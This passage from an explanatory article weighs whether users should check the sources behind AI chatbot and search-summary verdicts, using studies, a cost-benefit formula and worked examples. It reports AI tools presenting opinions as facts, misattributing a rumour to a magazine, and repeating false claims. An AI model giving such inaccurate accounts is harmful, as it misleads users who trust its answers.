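Xu and colleagues also found that source quality had little connection with how accurately the summaries reported the sources. A user who sees a respected newspaper among the links but doesn't open the article has learned little about whether it supports the answer.

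Estimates of how often cited pages support the claims in AI summaries vary widely. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's summaries on medical questions, an automated checker found support for only 47.1% of 12,175 statements. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, but they studied only 74 summaries and accepted support from any page a summary cited. The medical study may have set a stricter standard by comparing each statement with the pages cited for it.

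Reading the sources is most useful when the answer distorts them. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok and found unsupported statements in 12 of 40 answers. The tools presented opinions as facts more often than they invented names or numbers, which they rarely did. For instance, they repeated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers without attribution. Someone who opened the document would see whose view it was.

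In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, and the claim came from a video impersonating *Le Point* that Russian state media and pro-Russian websites had spread. A user who looked for the article would have had good reason to doubt the answer. Meta AI added only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

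### The case for deferring

Few people have time to read the sources behind every claim they see. Si and colleagues measured an extra 1.5 minutes per claim for reading the sources, which would add half an hour a day for someone who checks 20 claims.

Users may also be less accurate than the system, in which case they would make more mistakes by overruling it than by accepting its verdicts. In the Althea experiment, people who investigated claims by themselves were right 73% of the time, compared with 84% for people who read the tool's summary.

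NPR's results support this argument, because the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. NPR's standard was generous to the search engines, since a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine would be "ecstatic".

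Chatbots can also find evidence that most users would miss. Caulfield described how a chatbot found and summarised a Turkish source for him, the only one that had debunked a particular conspiracy theory. He now often starts with AI tools when a topic is outside his expertise, but he uses them to find sources, not just answers.

This argument is weaker for the AI summaries in search results. In NPR's test, the summaries left false stories unchallenged more often than ordinary results did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they covered, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. People who accept the answer at the top of a page may not know which kind of system wrote it.

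### The case against deferring

A system that is accurate on average can still have a much higher error rate on breaking news. Leaving aside problems with sources, the EBU's journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a test by *Wired* just after the US captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in which some AI systems answered that the capture hadn't happened.

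Accepting a verdict unread is riskier when a story is new, partly because reliable reports take time to appear. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that chatbots start citing new reporting and fact-checks as they become available. Until then, a chatbot may find only the rumour. This is also when users are most likely to want a quick check.

Chatbots also spread the same error to many people at once. In a Reuters Institute survey in nine countries, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). Google's AI summaries reach more than two billion users.

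If a million people each judge alone whether ten claims are true, and each is right 90% of the time, about 100,000 people will be wrong about each claim. If they all accept the verdicts of one system that is right about nine of the claims, they will all be wrong about the tenth. The total number of mistakes is the same, but a mistake that everyone shares could swing an election or start a panic, and few people would be left to point it out.

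Asking another chatbot isn't a reliable way to check a verdict. NewsGuard reported in 2025 that six of 11 chatbots repeated a false claim that China sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X also told users the claim was true.

A real chatbot's answer can vary with the user's location, language and earlier conversations. Companies can also correct a shared error for everyone at once. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. But corrections don't always happen. Grok still described an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real after Full Fact had published an article about it.

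Another objection is that whoever configures the system shapes its verdicts. For example, He and colleagues built left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots by choosing which news sites they used. Google decides when to show an AI summary. Xu and colleagues found one on 7.5% of political searches and 46.1% of searches about hobbies. Google says it limits summaries on sensitive topics, but doesn't publish its criteria.

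Outsiders can influence verdicts too. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which AI models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, apparently because the government controls Chinese-language media. Users' wording can also change the answer. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia got noticeably different Google summaries when their searches included words that suggested belief in a conspiracy theory, such as "15 minute city segregation" instead of "15-minute cities".

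Opening the links only partly answers this objection, because the system also chose the links. A user worried about who configured the system has to look elsewhere, as professional fact-checkers do.

### When does checking pay?

These arguments can be combined into a simple comparison. Checking is worth it when its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

(1 − a) · d · L > c + a · f · M

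The left side is the benefit of reading. The chance that the verdict is correct is a, so the chance that it is wrong is 1 − a. The chance that reading exposes a wrong verdict is d, and L is the loss from believing one. On the right side, c is the effort of reading, f is the chance that reading makes the user doubt a correct verdict, and M is the loss from that doubt.

For example, suppose a chatbot says that a rail strike will stop a woman's train on Friday. If she believes this and it's wrong, she wastes $100 on a hotel near her meeting. If she doubts it and it's right, she misses the meeting, which also costs her $100. The verdict has a 90% chance of being right. Reading the sources takes a few minutes, which she values at $2. If she reads them, she would spot a wrong verdict 60% of the time and doubt a right one 2% of the time.

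The benefit of checking is $6 (0.1 × 0.6 × $100) and the cost is $3.80 ($2 + 0.9 × 0.02 × $100), so she should check. If she were only curious and a mistake in either direction cost her $10, the benefit would be $0.60 and the cost $2.18, so accepting the verdict unread would be reasonable.

Higher stakes don't always make checking worthwhile. If the woman would doubt a right verdict 10% of the time, checking would cost her $11 for a benefit of $6. Doubling both losses would raise the cost to $20 and the benefit to only $12. When the two losses are equal and large enough that reading time hardly matters, checking is worthwhile only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). With a system that is 90% accurate, the user must be more than nine times as likely to doubt a wrong verdict as a right one. With one that is 75% accurate, the user must be more than three times as likely.

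The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether checking answers works better than accepting them all. People who could open the whole article rejected about 74% of wrong answers and 9% of right ones, so they were about eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At those rates, checking would raise accuracy from 75% to about 87%. With a system that is already 90% accurate, checking would lower accuracy slightly, to about 89%. The participants were checking details from scientific articles, though, and people checking news claims may do better or worse.

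The calculation changes if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Someone who wrongly believes a medicine is safe could be badly harmed, while someone who wrongly doubts it might only lose time asking a pharmacist. L is then much larger than M, so it makes sense to check even a very accurate system.

The chance that a verdict is right also depends on which verdict it is. Suppose that 80 of 100 rumours are false, and that a system labels 75% of false rumours and 85% of true ones correctly. It will label 37 rumours true, and only 17 of those labels (46%) will be right. It will label 63 false, and 60 of those labels (95%) will be right. For claims that are usually false, such as celebrity death rumours, a "true" verdict therefore needs checking much more than a "false" one.

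### How selective are users?

People can accept some verdicts and check others. Warren and colleagues' participants used 73.4% of right predictions and 35.7% of wrong ones, and asked for more research on the rest. The table applies these rates to 1,000 verdicts from a system that is 90% accurate.

| | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share of used verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts everything | 900 used | 100 used | 10% |
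| User is as selective as Warren and colleagues' participants | 661 used, 239 set aside | 36 used, 64 set aside | About 5% |

When people are selective, they halve the share of errors among the verdicts they use, but they also set aside about 27% of the correct ones. Almost four in five of the 303 verdicts they set aside are correct.

The harm from setting aside a correct verdict depends on what the user does next. "Do more research" isn't a rejection, so a user who does the research and reaches the same answer loses only some time, and M in the formula is small. If the user does no research and goes on believing a rumour that the system had correctly called false, M could be as large as L.

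The rates may also not apply to a more accurate system, because half of the verdicts in that experiment were wrong. People who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them, and would then accept a larger share of both the right and the wrong verdicts.

### Can searching make things worse?

One objection to telling people to check is that their own searches may mislead them. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked people in the US to judge popular news articles, most within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles to establish which were false.

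In an experiment with 3,006 people, a random half were encouraged to search online, and they were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the rest to rate a false article as true. In another experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again, and belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points. Belief also rose by 6.7 points when people searched for information about false COVID-19 articles.

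In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false". If people responded to an AI's correct and incorrect verdicts in the same way, f would be about three times d for these articles, and searching would do more harm than good unless the system was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

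In a further experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the search results and found that the harm was concentrated among people who got lower-quality results, so reading sources isn't generally harmful. Publishers of false stories often copy one another and use distinctive phrases, so someone who searches for those phrases finds the same story on several sites. A user who opens a reliable report that contradicts the story is in a much better position to judge it.

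Searching has also helped in some cases. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched false videos about the pandemic and then searched for information about them. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They may have found more debunking than Aslett and colleagues' participants, who were looking up stories that had just come out.

AI search may be safer than ordinary search when reliable reports are scarce. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Kylan Rutherford describes a follow-up study in which the same New York University research centre compared Google with Perplexity. Both increased belief in false stories on topics with few reliable sources, but Perplexity increased it much less. The increase almost disappeared among people who used Perplexity effectively, though such people may be better at judging news anyway. Some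 Perplexity users also checked its answers on Google, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two tools.

Rutherford advises waiting an hour or two on a breaking story, because reliable outlets will soon cover anything important. Waiting is less useful for obscure stories that those outlets never cover. When Aslett and colleagues had new participants search for the same false articles three to six months after publication, searching still raised belief in the articles by 6.6 points. If neither the chatbot nor the user can find a reliable source, the user can leave the question open, which does little harm unless a decision depends on it.
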